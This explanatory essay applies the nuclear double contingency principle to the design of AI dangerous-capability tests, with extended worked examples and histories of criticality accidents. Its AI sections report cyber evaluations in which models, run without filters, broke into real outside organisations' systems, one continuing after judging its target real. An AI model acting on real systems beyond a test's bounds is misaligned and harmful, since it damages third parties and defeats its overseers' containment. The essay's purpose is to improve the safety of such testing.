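# The double contingency principle as a design rule for dangerous capability experiments on AI models

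## What is a criticality accident, and what is a dangerous capability experiment?

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of engineering that prevents these accidents wherever people process, store or move uranium and plutonium outside a reactor. One of its main design rules, the double contingency principle, requires that an accident be possible only after at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes. A dangerous capability experiment tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computers. Developers often run these tests on models without their usual safeguards, and the tests can go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into the systems of three outside organisations during exercises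 that should have stayed in a closed environment.

The double contingency principle, a nuclear safety rule, may be a useful guide to designing dangerous capability experiments. No published work appears to apply it to them by name, so the comparison is not yet established in either field. It has to start by defining an accident in each.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. Uranium-235 (U-235), the form of uranium that splits readily, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. When a U-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split into two fragments and release energy, radiation and several new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus and continue a chain reaction, enter a nucleus that does not split, or escape the material.

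Pruvost and Paxton (1996), in the *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide*, express the balance between these outcomes as a single ratio, the effective neutron multiplication factor, or k:

k = rate of neutron production by fission ÷ rate of neutron loss by absorption and leakage

A system with k below 1 is subcritical, which means that chains still start in it but die out. If 1,000 neutrons are present and k is 0.9, the next generation has 900 neutrons, the one after that has 810, and the total comes to about 10,000 by the time the reaction ends. That total is the starting number divided by (1 − k), so at k = 0.99 the same 1,000 neutrons lead to 100,000, and the total grows without limit as k approaches 1. At exactly 1 the system is critical and the reaction sustains itself. Above 1 it is supercritical and each generation is larger than the last. At k = 1.01, a thousand generations multiply the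 number of neutrons by more than 20,000. That growth usually takes a fraction of a second, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), a training guide for people who handle nuclear material.

A criticality accident is an unintended self-sustaining chain reaction, which releases a burst of radiation. It does little damage to buildings or equipment but can kill people standing close by. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper by the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division, puts the dose from a burst of 10¹⁷ fissions at some 20,000 rads one foot away, which is fatal. The people who died in processing plants were within about a metre of the material. The energy of the burst typically boils, melts or pushes apart the material within seconds, which brings k back below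 1, although the reaction can start again once the material settles. Idaho National Laboratory tells its trainees that there might be no sound, flash or noticeable heat. An operator cannot watch a tank and step in when it starts to look dangerous, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 such accidents. Thirty-eight happened in critical experiments or research reactors, and 22 in process plants, where nobody intended to come near a chain reaction. In 21 of the 22 plant accidents, the material was a solution or slurry. Liquids leak, flow and collect in unexpected places, and they need far less uranium to go critical than solid metal does.

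### One tank of uranium solution

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Guidance for Nuclear Criticality Safety* gives limits below which a solution of uranyl nitrate (uranium dissolved in nitric acid) stays subcritical, even when nearly all the uranium is U-235. There are separate limits for the mass of U-235, the volume, the concentration, the diameter of a cylinder and the thickness of a flat layer. Staying below any one of them is enough, provided that the solution stays uniform and its surroundings send back no more neutrons than a thick layer of water would.

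Suppose a plant has 15 litres of solution containing 100 grams of U-235 per litre, and can put it in either a tall cylinder 13 cm across or a drum 30 cm across.

| Quantity | Subcritical limit | Tall cylinder | Drum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of U-235 | 0.78 kg | 1.5 kg | 1.5 kg |
| Volume | 6.2 litres | 15 litres | 15 litres |
| Concentration of U-235 | 11.6 g per litre | 100 g per litre | 100 g per litre |
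| Diameter | 14.4 cm | 13 cm | 30 cm |
| Depth of liquid | 4.9 cm | 113 cm | 21 cm |

The cylinder breaks four of the five limits and is still subcritical, because it meets the one for diameter. No point in the liquid is more than 6.5 cm from the wall, so enough neutrons escape through the sides to keep the chain reaction from sustaining itself, however tall the column is. The drum holds the same liquid and meets none of the limits. It might not go critical, since a subcritical limit leaves some allowance for uncertainty, but the table does not rule it out.

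Mass works in the obvious direction. More U-235 means more nuclei for a neutron to hit, and k rises.

Water has two opposite effects. Fission neutrons start out fast, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting U-235. A hydrogen nucleus has about the same mass as a neutron, so a collision between them takes away much of the neutron's speed. Idaho National Laboratory gives the smallest critical mass of U-235, when surrounded by water, as 22.8 kg for a solid metal sphere and 0.80 kg for a sphere of solution. But hydrogen also absorbs neutrons. In a very dilute solution, this absorption outweighs the benefit of slowing them, and below about 12 grams of U-235 per litre no quantity of solution in any shape will sustain a chain reaction. Diluting a strong solution in a large vessel can therefore raise k before it lowers it.

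A weak solution is also safe only while it stays weak. If water evaporates, or uranium comes out of solution and settles at the bottom, the uranium becomes more concentrated and the limit no longer applies. For mixtures that might not be uniform, CNSC lowers the mass limit to 0.70 kg.

The material around a tank also affects whether its contents go critical. A reflector is any material that scatters escaping neutrons back in, giving them another chance to cause fission. A bare sphere of U-235 metal needs 46.8 kg to go critical, but 13.5 kg is enough inside about 19 cm of graphite. Concrete and the human body are also good reflectors, so a person leaning against a vessel can raise its k. Shape and reflection both contributed to the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan. McLaughlin and colleagues recount that 45 litres of solution, which would have been far below critical in the intended storage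 tanks, went supercritical in a wider vessel. The reaction stopped only after workers had drained the water jacket around that vessel.

Tanks also exchange neutrons with each other. *Criticality Safety in Processing Plants*, a later chapter of Pruvost and Paxton's guide, analyses a row of eight storage cylinders for low-enriched uranium, which can be wider because less of the uranium is U-235. One cylinder 26.6 cm across, with a thin layer of water around it, has a k of 0.725. The full row, standing near a concrete wall, has a k of 0.785. Cylinders 31.5 cm across would hold about 40 per cent more, and a simpler calculation for those gave a k of 0.9. That is still subcritical, but the chapter would allow the wider design only after a careful study of what might go wrong. Where a plant relies on calculation to show that it is safe, a 2018 document from CNSC requires a margin of at least 5 per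 cent in k, on top of allowances for error in the calculation, which in practice means keeping k below about 0.95.

### Why developers set models to break into computers

A dangerous capability experiment on an AI model starts with a practical problem rather than an equation. A developer has to decide what protections to put around a new model without yet knowing how good it is at hacking. Anthropic gives this as its reason for testing. It began in February 2025 by running one of its Claude models on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises, and has since added benchmarks that measure whether models can find previously unknown software flaws. Outside firms build and help run some of the tests.

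Governments want similar measurements to track how fast the threat is growing. The UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish on their own had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The article argues that hacking skill has advanced faster than other dangerous skills because training favours work that is easy to check, such as code, and because cyber operations take place entirely online. A model with a terminal and a network connection can carry out much of an attack itself, whereas someone who gets good advice about a pathogen from a model still needs materials and a laboratory.

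A high test score is not enough to establish how dangerous a model is. CSIS would count a skill as dangerous only when it weakens something that currently keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm, and would compare what novices, experts and states can do with and without the model. Most tests measure only whether the model can solve an exercise, which is a less strict standard.

The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, which human security specialists also use for training. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag, and the tester does not tell it how. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or does not.

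The exercise takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. Most of Anthropic's test environments have no internet connection, and the model's prompt includes this fact. Internet access and lifelike targets make a test a better guide to what a model could do in the world, but they also make mistakes more serious. Anthropic asks for a wider discussion of how to weigh these two effects against each other.

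The hacking in the exercise is real, even though the target company is made up. The same steps would work against a real machine with the same weakness, so the exercise's safety depends on where it takes place. Anthropic now warns against assuming that a fictional target makes it harmless.

### Two kinds of unrestricted model

A model in public use normally has two kinds of safeguards. Software around the model includes automated filters, called classifiers, that look for misuse, and monitoring of how people use the model. Training also makes the model itself refuse harmful requests. Either kind would interfere with measuring ability. If a filter stops an attack halfway or the model declines to try, the tester cannot tell whether the low score means that the model lacks the skill or that the safeguard worked. Anthropic says it runs these tests without the safeguards of its public models because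 it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. It adds that this is safe only if the containment is sound.

An unrestricted model is one that runs without some or all of the safeguards it has in public use. The tester may switch off the filters and monitoring but leave the safety training intact, as with all the models in Anthropic's three incidents. Alternatively, the tester may use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic sometimes tests these too.

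This difference affects how many protections a test has. A test of a helpful-only model relies almost entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it. A model that keeps its safety training might also hold back by itself. One of Anthropic's models did stop after concluding that its target was real, but another reached the same conclusion and carried on. Relying heavily on this restraint would be rash, because a capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to attack, and a well-trained model has good reason to comply while it believes it is in a simulation. The prompt had told these models that they were in one. Switching off the filters, however, removed a protection that would probably have worked, since Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

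### What counts as an accident in an AI test

For an offensive cyber test, the accident is an unauthorised action by the model on a real system outside the test, whether that system belongs to a stranger or to the developer. A successful break-in against a simulated target doesn't count, since that is what the test is for. An open route to the internet that the model never uses is a lost protection rather than an accident, comparable to a tank that holds more uranium than its limit allows while k is still below 1.

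The definition does not depend on the model's intentions. Anthropic's models intruded into the systems of real organisations, although Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. For most of each run, the models treated those systems as part of the exercise.

An engineer can calculate k for a tank and say how far it is from criticality, but nobody has an equivalent number for a sandbox containing a capable model. Any such number would depend on the model's ability, which is what the test is meant to measure. This difference affects every conclusion drawn from comparing the two kinds of accident.

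Tests of biological knowledge risk a different accident, the release of dangerous information, which can do harm without the model touching any outside system. The comparison does not cover that accident, which would need its own analysis.

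## What does the double contingency principle require?

The double contingency principle is one sentence in ANSI/ANS-8.1, the American national standard for work with fissionable material outside reactors, published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS). In the current wording, quoted in ANS (2026), process designs "should incorporate sufficient factors of safety" so that a criticality accident becomes possible only after "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions".

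The wording of the principle has changed little in forty years. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997), a Los Alamos National Laboratory course manual, quotes the 1983 edition of the ANS standard, in which designs "should, in general," meet the rule. A US Department of Energy standard (DOE, 2007) quotes the 1998 edition, which drops "in general". The current edition dates from 2014. ANS reaffirmed it in 2023 and has issued an erratum.

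The thinking behind the rule is older. Schlesser's manual reprints a 1972 text by Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos, who based criticality safety on engineering principles tested before anyone handled fissile material. Paxton also wanted regulations to leave designers more than one route to safety. He argued that permitting only one may lead to an awkward process that operators then improvise around. The double contingency principle fits this view because it is a recommendation, not a requirement.

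Its brevity has caused trouble, though. One lecture in the Los Alamos course had the title "Double Contingency: Why All the Fuss and Confusion?"

### The wording, term by term

A process condition is the state of an operation, described by parameters such as mass, volume and concentration. DOE's *Definitions and Acronyms* (2007) defines a contingency as an unlikely change in a process condition. A control is the equipment or procedure that keeps a parameter within its limits. If a tank fills past its limit, the overfilling is the contingency, and the drain or operator that should have prevented it is the control.

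Regulators disagree about whether the two changes must involve different parameters. According to DOE's *Process Analysis* (2007), the standard is meant to have a plant control two independent parameters. If an accident is credible and the plant controls only one, DOE concludes that the process does not meet the principle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial fuel plants, is less strict. Its staff guide, *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005), accepts two controls on one parameter if nothing can defeat both. NRC still prefers two parameters, because full independence is hard to achieve with one.

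"At least two" refers to changes in process conditions, not to controls. One control can be enough if it has no credible way to fail. NRC's example is a narrow vessel of thick steel in surroundings that cannot corrode it. Most processes need more than two controls because they have several routes to an accident, and each route needs its own protection.

"Unlikely" has no numerical threshold. NRC expects an unlikely change to happen rarely, or not at all, during the life of the facility. Its staff should judge this from features they can check, such as safety margins, backup equipment and whether heat or corrosion could damage a control. An event that happens regularly cannot count as a contingency. When a supposedly unlikely event does happen, NRC generally treats it as a sign of a design flaw.

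NRC's *NMSS-0021* describes a dispute over the word "unlikely" at two uranium enrichment plants. Inspectors found that the plants were counting "unlikely events" as one half of their double contingency protection without any specific control that made the events unlikely. At Portsmouth, one such event was the failure of a bank of evaporators that had a history of failing. NRC held that few events apart from earthquakes, floods and the like are unlikely by nature, and that for other events the plant has to identify and maintain whatever in its equipment or procedures makes them unlikely.

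The size of the change matters as well. According to DOE's *Discussion of Contingencies* (1999), part of a guide for DOE reviewers, an analyst who lists "overbatch" (putting too much material into a vessel) as a contingency has to show that any excess, however small, is unlikely. Small excesses do happen, so if the largest credible error is a double batch, the analyst should write "double batching" and treat smaller errors as expected. A plant that cannot show that a change is unlikely and independent must treat it as part of normal operation (DOE 1999).

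The standard's working group considered defining "unlikely" and "credible" but decided not to. Bowen (2020), in *The Importance of Formality of Operations for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, explains that both words depend on how well a site trains its people, follows its procedures and responds to problems, all of which change over time. Bowen, who chaired the ANS subcommittee responsible for the standard, compares a year with few procedural violations at a site to a later year with many. An event that was unlikely in the first year might not be in the second, so an analysis can go out of date even if the equipment hasn't changed. Bowen suggests tracking violations as one way to notice this.

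NRC considers two changes "independent" if neither causes the other or even makes it more likely, and if no credible single event could cause both. It adds that related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, are generally not independent enough.

Two changes are "concurrent" if the first is still in effect when the second happens, even if they don't start at the same time. If a drain blocks in March and someone pumps in the wrong solution in June, the two are concurrent unless somebody cleared the drain in between. NRC therefore wants plants to find and correct a failure in much less time than they expect to pass between failures. NRC's rule for spent fuel, *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety*, makes this explicit by referring to "concurrent or sequential changes".

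### A recommendation beside a requirement

In ANSI/ANS-8.1, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The double contingency principle is a recommendation, one of seven technical practices that help a plant meet the standard's process analysis requirement. Before a plant starts a new operation or changes an existing one, it must determine that the whole process will stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions.

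The industry had come to focus on the double contingency recommendation. Bowen and Brown (2015), in *An overview of the 2014 revision of ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014*, describe a working group with experts from 14 sites, many of which framed their process analysis in terms of double contingency. The group added an appendix that puts the emphasis back on staying subcritical.

The two rules usually give the same result. Engineers generally judge that two unlikely, independent changes will not credibly be in effect together, so if an accident needs both, every credible condition is subcritical and the plant has met the requirement. But Bowen and Brown point out that one abnormal condition can change several process conditions at once. A fire that sets off the sprinklers might put water both in and around a container, which adds moderation (the slowing of neutrons) and reflection. A designer who counted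 those as two independent changes would wrongly conclude that the process satisfies double contingency. Process analysis catches this mistake because the designer must check whether the material stays subcritical under all the fire's effects combined.

ANS leaves the meaning of "credible" to the people who know the operation, mainly the criticality safety staff and the supervisors, and accepts that it can differ from one site to another.

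### How the rule became binding

A standard is binding only once a regulator or a contract adopts it. DOE, which authorises the US government's nuclear facilities, put the principle into its departmental orders. DOE (1993), an early guide to writing criticality safety evaluations, cites two such orders and calls for each evaluation to demonstrate compliance. By 2007 the corresponding instruction used the word "shall", and every evaluation had to document that an accident would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes. DOE could approve exceptions, since two independent parameters cannot be controlled in some processes.

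DOE approved a new main order on criticality safety, *Facility Safety* (2026), on 5 August this year. It replaced DOE (2012), which required criticality safety programmes to satisfy the whole ANSI/ANS-8 series of standards unless DOE approved a modification. The new order still requires that series and the 2017 edition of DOE's evaluation standard, but allows alternatives if the authority that approves the facility's safety case agrees.

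The NRC put the principle into federal regulations. Section 70.4 of Title 10 defines it, and section 70.64 requires the design of new facilities and processes to include "adherence to the double contingency principle". Tripp, an NRC engineer, explains in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements* that older plants are mostly bound by promises in their licences. Tripp ranks the principle below the duty to stay subcritical, a separate requirement in section 70.61.

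The regulatory definition keeps the word "should", which the NRC reads as allowing for cases where strict adherence is not practicable. It expects such cases to be exceedingly rare and wants a convincing demonstration each time. Complying with the principle does not automatically demonstrate subcriticality. A plant that wants to rely on it for that purpose must show that the material stays subcritical, with a margin, after either contingency. It must also formally designate the controls as safety items and keep them reliable enough that each contingency remains unlikely.

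A related standard, ANSI/ANS-8.10, makes one broad exception. It allows a process in which a single unlikely change could cause an accident, provided that shielding and confinement protect people from the result. The dose should not exceed 10 rem to anyone outside the shielded area, or 0.5 rem to anyone outside the restricted area. ANS explains that management may then accept a higher chance of an accident, because the consequences would be mainly disruption and cost. Designers should still keep these processes to a minimum. Where prevention relies mainly on procedures, no single inadvertent departure from them should be able to cause an accident. The ordinary rules apply again when someone goes inside the shielding, for example to do maintenance.

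### Why counting controls is not enough

The standard ranks safe equipment dimensions above administrative limits. NRC's regulations similarly put passive equipment, such as a narrow tank, generally first, followed by active equipment, such as a valve that closes on a signal from a detector, and then procedures. A narrow tank works even if nobody remembers why it is narrow. But NRC does not accept a safe shape automatically. It rejects a vessel that pressure could bulge beyond its safe diameter. It also rejects one whose dimensions nobody has recorded as a safety control, since a later engineer might replace it with a wider one.

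Procedures are harder to count toward this requirement. DOE's *Helpful Rules of Thumb* (1999), from the same review guide, generally does not treat the failure of a single administrative control as a contingency. People forget checks, miscount containers and put things too close together too often for a reviewer to call such errors unlikely. If two independent administrative controls must both fail before criticality becomes possible, DOE would probably accept their combined failure as one valid contingency. In its example, a worker signs to confirm that the valves are in the right position, and someone at least as qualified later does a separate check and signs too.

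By that estimate, a process protected only by procedures would need about four of them to have two contingencies. NRC is more willing to accept two procedures, but only if they are independent, the task is hard to get wrong, and the margin is large. In two of its examples, workers must store containers in a single layer, at least 24 inches apart. NRC accepts the first store, where an accident would require someone to gather a very large number of containers into a rounded heap and surround it closely with water. It rejects the second, where a few containers 23 inches apart would go critical.

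Other arrangements don't qualify because nobody would notice a loss of protection. If a double-walled vessel has no way to detect a leak between its walls, the inner wall could fail unnoticed years before the outer one. The NRC rejects this arrangement for a type of vessel known to leak. It accepts a narrow column of solution standing in a shallow basin if staff are always present and would see a leak, or if they regularly inspect both the column and the basin.

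Vague instructions also get no credit. NRC gives the examples of telling an operator to judge a solution's concentration from its colour or to confirm that a tank is "essentially empty". Complicated instructions get little more credit, because a procedure with many steps can go wrong in many places.

The same number of controls can thus be too few for one process and more than enough for another. DOE warns against rules that set a fixed number, such as three contingencies or four controls, even for the stronger claim that an accident is not credible. It gives reviewers a more useful approach for any process, which is to ask "How bad can the situation credibly get?" and then whether the process would still be subcritical.

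### A tank with a concentration limit and a volume limit

An imaginary tank can hold 40 litres of uranium solution and is too wide for its shape alone to prevent a chain reaction. The plant fills it in batches, limiting each batch to 6 litres and the solution to 5 grams of U-235 per litre. A detector on the inlet pipe closes a valve if the solution is too strong. An overflow drain at the 6-litre mark carries any excess into a tray that is too shallow for a chain reaction. The strongest solution anywhere in the plant contains 60 grams per litre.

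Some uranium may settle out as a solid and stay behind when operators empty the tank, so they clean it after every ten batches. The plant cannot show that settling is unlikely, so settling counts as part of normal operation. Each batch contains at most 30 grams of U-235 (6 litres at 5 grams per litre). If all of it stayed behind every time, the tank would hold 300 grams after ten batches.

The natural yardstick is the Canadian limit of 700 grams for mixtures that may not be uniform. It already allows for water on all sides, so a flood around the tank needs no separate entry. That leaves three contingencies:

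- Strong solution gets past the detector.
- The drain blocks and the tank fills to the top.
- Operators miss a cleaning, so that solids build up over twenty batches.

The table gives the most U-235 the tank could hold if each fault came at the worst moment, on the last batch before a cleaning.

| What has gone wrong | U-235 in the tank | Within 700 g? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 g | Yes |
| Strong solution | 270 + 360 = 630 g | Yes |
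| Blocked drain | 270 + 200 = 470 g | Yes |
| Missed cleaning | 600 g | Yes |
| Strong solution and blocked drain | 270 + 2,400 = 2,670 g | No |
| Strong solution and missed cleaning | 570 + 360 = 930 g | No |
| Blocked drain and missed cleaning | 570 + 200 = 770 g | No |

No single contingency puts the tank over the limit, but every pair does. The first pair is by far the worst, with more than three times the smallest critical mass of U-235 in solution. Each pair has to pass the test for independence.

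The strong solution and the blocked drain meet the independence requirement if the engineers can show that strong solution does not leave crystals in the drain. If it did, the first failure would make the second more likely. A power cut cannot disable both controls, because the detector needs electricity and the drain is only a pipe. If the plant had used an electric level switch instead of the drain, a single power cut might have disabled both.

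The strong solution and the missed cleaning can share a cause. Suppose one technician cleans the tank and tests the detector on the same visit. If the plant cancels that visit, the solids stay in the tank and a faulty detector stays in service. This pair doesn't meet the principle's requirement of independence, so the plant should give the two jobs to different people on different schedules.

The blocked drain and the missed cleaning can't be treated as independent, because solids that build up in the tank could clog the drain. The plant can instead add margin by cleaning after every eight batches. A missed cleaning followed by an overfilled batch would then leave at most 650 grams in the tank, which is within the limit even if one failure leads to the other. The strong solution and the missed cleaning would still add up to 810 grams, so the two jobs would still need to be separate.

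Changing how the plant sets its limits could undo the protection completely. Suppose the plant removes the drain and the detector so that it can use the full 40 litres, and relies on a laboratory sample instead. The operator may now pump in any volume that, according to the sample, contains no more than 30 grams of U-235. At 5 grams per litre the limit is 6 litres, and at 1 gram per litre it is 30 litres. The plant still controls two parameters, with a limit on concentration and a limit on volume.

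Then someone takes the sample from the wrong vessel. The laboratory reports 1 gram per litre, but the solution in the pipe contains 60, and the operator correctly pumps in 30 litres. The tank now holds 1.8 kilograms of U-235. Schlesser gives 1.6 kilograms as the smallest critical mass for a solution with no reflector, so this tank could go critical even without water around it. One mistake has broken both limits, because the volume limit came from the same sample as the concentration.

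DOE warns reviewers not to let two contingencies rely on the same sample result. A second sample taken by a second operator would make the mistake less likely, but NRC does not generally accept two samples alone as meeting the double contingency principle, because it is difficult to make them completely independent. The plant needs a volume limit that holds even when the laboratory's result is wrong, and the drain provided one.

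## Why did process accidents happen despite several controls?

In the imaginary plant, one bad sample broke two limits at once. Real plants have had similar accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues found more than one cause behind each of the 22 process-plant accidents. Human error was the dominant cause every time, and the review puts some of the responsibility for each accident on supervisors, senior managers and regulators. Equipment breakdown played a minor part or none, and no accident came from an analyst's faulty calculation.

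The double contingency principle requires a process to be designed so that an accident takes at least two failures. If several things had to go wrong before every accident, the plants would appear to have had this protection, and it wasn't enough.

Part of the explanation is that the review counts poor training and inattentive regulators as causes, though neither is a change in a process condition. An accident can therefore have five causes and only one contingency. The review also lists only accidents, so it leaves out cases where a plant lost one of two sound controls and somebody fixed it in time. Many of the plants also never set out to follow the double contingency principle. The first national standards date from the mid-1960s, and 14 of the 22 accidents had happened by the end of 1964.

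The finding about equipment also needs qualifying, because an engineered control, meaning one built into the equipment, failed at Novosibirsk in Russia. Two flat tanks there relied for safety on being only 100 mm thick. After an accident in 1997, investigators measured up to 132 mm in places, because the tanks had slowly bulged. A crust of uranium had also built up inside them, and the plant had gone from 36 per cent to 90 per cent enrichment without consulting the regulator.

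Four of the accidents have histories detailed enough to try to judge whether the failures were unlikely and independent, as the rule requires. McLaughlin and colleagues describe the events but do not sort them into contingencies, so any sorting is an interpretation made with hindsight.

| Accident | Limit in force | What the vessel held | Vessel | Deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee, 1958 | Storage only in vessels 12.7 cm across | 2.1 kg of U-235 in 56 litres | Drum 55 cm across | 0 |
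| Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, 1964 | 800 parts per million of uranium | 2.8 kg of uranium in 51 litres | Mixing vessel 46 cm across | 1 |
| Mayak, Russia, 1968 | 400 g of plutonium in the tank | About 1.5 kg of plutonium in 29 litres | 60-litre vessel | 1 |
| Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | 2.4 kg of uranium per batch | About 16.6 kg of uranium in 45 litres | Tank 45 cm across | 2 |

### Y-12: uranium in the rinse water

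In June 1958, staff at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge shut down a uranium recovery building for several days to take an inventory. They dismantled and cleaned three storage vessels, which were too narrow to go critical with the solutions they were meant to hold. On 16 June, operators filled the reassembled vessels with water to check for leaks.

A neighbouring wing of the building had already restarted. During the night, uranium solution from that wing seeped through a valve that was not fully closed and collected in one of the three vessels. The night supervisor twice found solution in a glass pipe connected to the same system. He traced it to a different valve, closed that one and had the pipe drained. Accounts conflict on whether he told his replacement at seven in the morning, and the operating log has no record of it.

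The leak test supervisor knew the vessels were clean and his own wing had not restarted, so he saw no need to look at the level indicators or check which valves were open. He did tell the operators to check the valve from the other wing, and one of them tightened it at about half past one. By then the uranium was already in the vessel. Shortly before two o'clock they drained the vessels into an ordinary 208-litre drum, and the uranium solution ran out before the water.

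An operator stood by the drum to watch for anything unusual, but for some reason he did not notice that the liquid was yellow. He saw fumes, stepped back, and a few seconds later there was a blue flash. Eight people received significant doses, the highest 461 rem. Water kept running in, which first strengthened the reaction and then, after about 20 minutes, diluted the solution enough to stop it. McLaughlin and colleagues think that at least one person survived only because the evacuation was quick and orderly.

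This accident needed only a single contingency, a leak through a valve, and the night shift had just shown that such leaks happened. The leak put uranium where there should have been water. The uranium then went into a wide drum instead of a narrow vessel, because draining into the drum was the normal last step of a leak test. Several checks could still have caught the problem, but the belief that the vessels held only water removed two of them, the level indicators and the valve positions, and may have made the man at the drum less watchful. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two or more controls.

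### Wood River Junction: the wrong bottle

The plant at Wood River Junction recovered uranium from scrap left over from making reactor fuel. It cleaned its uranium solution with a solvent, trichloroethane. The designers expected each charge of solvent to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week, so used solvent containing traces of uranium piled up. To recover this uranium, operators shook the solvent with sodium carbonate solution in 11-litre bottles that were only 12.7 cm across.

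This work was slow, and on 16 July 1964 a supervisor facing a large backlog let one operator use a wide mixing vessel instead, provided that the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. A bottle at that limit holds about 10 grams of uranium. One operator on another shift also learned of the new method. The plant's licence did not cover washing solvent by any method, and the regulator had not visited since the plant opened in March.

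Until that day, an accident needed both a strong solution and a wide vessel. The supervisor's decision, rather than a breakage or a slip, removed the control on vessel width, so a strong solution alone could now cause an accident. Until someone reversed that decision, the loss of the control would be concurrent with any later failure.

On 23 July staff dismantled a faulty evaporator and found a plug of uranium crystals in a connecting pipe. They dissolved the plug with steam and drained the solution, which contained 256 grams of uranium per litre, into correctly labelled bottles of the same type as those used for solvent. The next evening, an operator asked his supervisor whether he should wash some solvent and was told he didn't need to. He went ahead anyway, perhaps because he wanted an empty bottle, but picked up a bottle of the uranium solution. The reaction started when he had poured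 in nearly all of it. He received a dose of about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the vessel. The superintendent switched off the stirrer. As the liquid settled out of its whirlpool into a more compact shape, it went critical again. Neither man realised this until dose estimates showed that they had received about 60 and 100 rad.

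Bad luck played a part, since the evaporator fault was unrelated to the solvent backlog. But by then the plant was relying on a label and a spoken instruction to keep 2.8 kilograms of uranium out of the wide vessel. By DOE's rule of thumb, two such administrative controls would count as one contingency at best. It was also hard to call a mix-up unlikely when the bottles were identical.

### Mayak: a tank over its limit

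At the Mayak plutonium plant, two 1,000-litre tanks in a basement collected very dilute watery waste. A small research project nearby was testing organic solvents that draw plutonium out of water and concentrate it. The original pipework kept these solvents out of the tanks, but later changes opened three possible routes in, and solvent built up in one tank without anyone realising. The solvent floated on the water, while the tank's neutron detectors were near the bottom.

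On the evening of 10 December 1968, a sample suggested that this tank held about 480 grams of plutonium, 80 grams over its limit. The shift supervisor ordered two more samples, as the regulations required, and both contained solvent, which the equipment further along could not process. Without waiting for the results from these samples, he decided to take the solvent off the top and then move some of the water to the other tank, which would bring the first tank back within its limit.

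Two operators fitted a 20-litre glass bottle with rubber hoses and a cloth plug. They sucked solvent into the bottle and emptied it into a 60-litre vessel. Regulations prohibited both the makeshift equipment and the wide vessel. The liquid was dark brown, a sign of a high plutonium concentration. One operator was emptying the bottle for the second time when he saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat. He survived, but surgeons amputated both his legs and one hand.

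Everyone evacuated. The shift supervisor then insisted on going back, tricked the radiation control supervisor into leaving the area, and went into the room alone. Spilled solution suggested that he had tried to move the vessel or tip its contents into a floor drain. His action set off another burst, larger than the first. He received about 2,450 rem and died a month later.

This accident involved two changes in conditions, solvent in the tank and then solvent in a wide vessel, but they plainly fail NRC's test of independence. The first began with pipework and led to the second, because the supervisor was improvising a way to get rid of the solvent. The protections against the second change were all administrative, and they depended on the same supervisor, who was trying to get a tank back within its limit. The case fits the advice of McLaughlin and colleagues, who want plants to encourage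 people to report their own upsets because at least one fatal accident came from a supervisor's eagerness to put things right before management found out.

### Tokaimura: a procedure that changed in steps

The Japanese company JCO mostly processed uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less. It also had a small building, used about two months a year, where it made more highly enriched material for an experimental reactor called Joyo. In September 1999 three workers there were preparing an order of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent.

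The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) describes how the licence at Tokaimura was supposed to prevent an accident. The licence limited the building to 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time at this enrichment, and required the solution to pass through a tall column with a safe shape. The column also controlled how much material could go on to a wider vessel, the precipitation tank. An accident therefore required both several batches in one place and a vessel of unsafe shape. But only the procedure, and no physical barrier, stopped workers from leaving the intended route and carrying solution to the wrong tank by hand.

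The accident happened in the last stage of the work, when workers dissolved purified uranium powder in nitric acid and mixed the batches into a uniform product. JCO had been changing this stage for years. In the 1980s, according to the Japanese campaign group CNIC, it made the solution uniform by "cross-blending", or combining portions of different batches. From around 1993, workers dissolved the powder in 10-litre steel buckets instead of the approved dissolution tank, which saved about an hour. Then they began mixing whole batches in the column.

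The IAEA treats mixing in the column as part of the approved procedure, but the quantities far exceeded what the procedure allowed. *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, reports that workers put as much as 16 kilograms into the column during the production runs of 1995 and 1996, nearly seven times the limit. No criticality accident occurred because the column was narrow enough to keep even that amount subcritical. The plant had lost the mass limit, one of its two protections, and nobody restored it.

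JCO wrote a new operating manual that allowed the buckets after they were already in use. The manual dates from November 1996 according to the IAEA and from 1997 according to NRC (2000), which reviewed the accident for lessons that might apply in the United States. The manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the manual, but the safety management division did not review it. Company spokesmen later told the media that JCO had not submitted it to the regulator because the company knew the regulator would refuse it.

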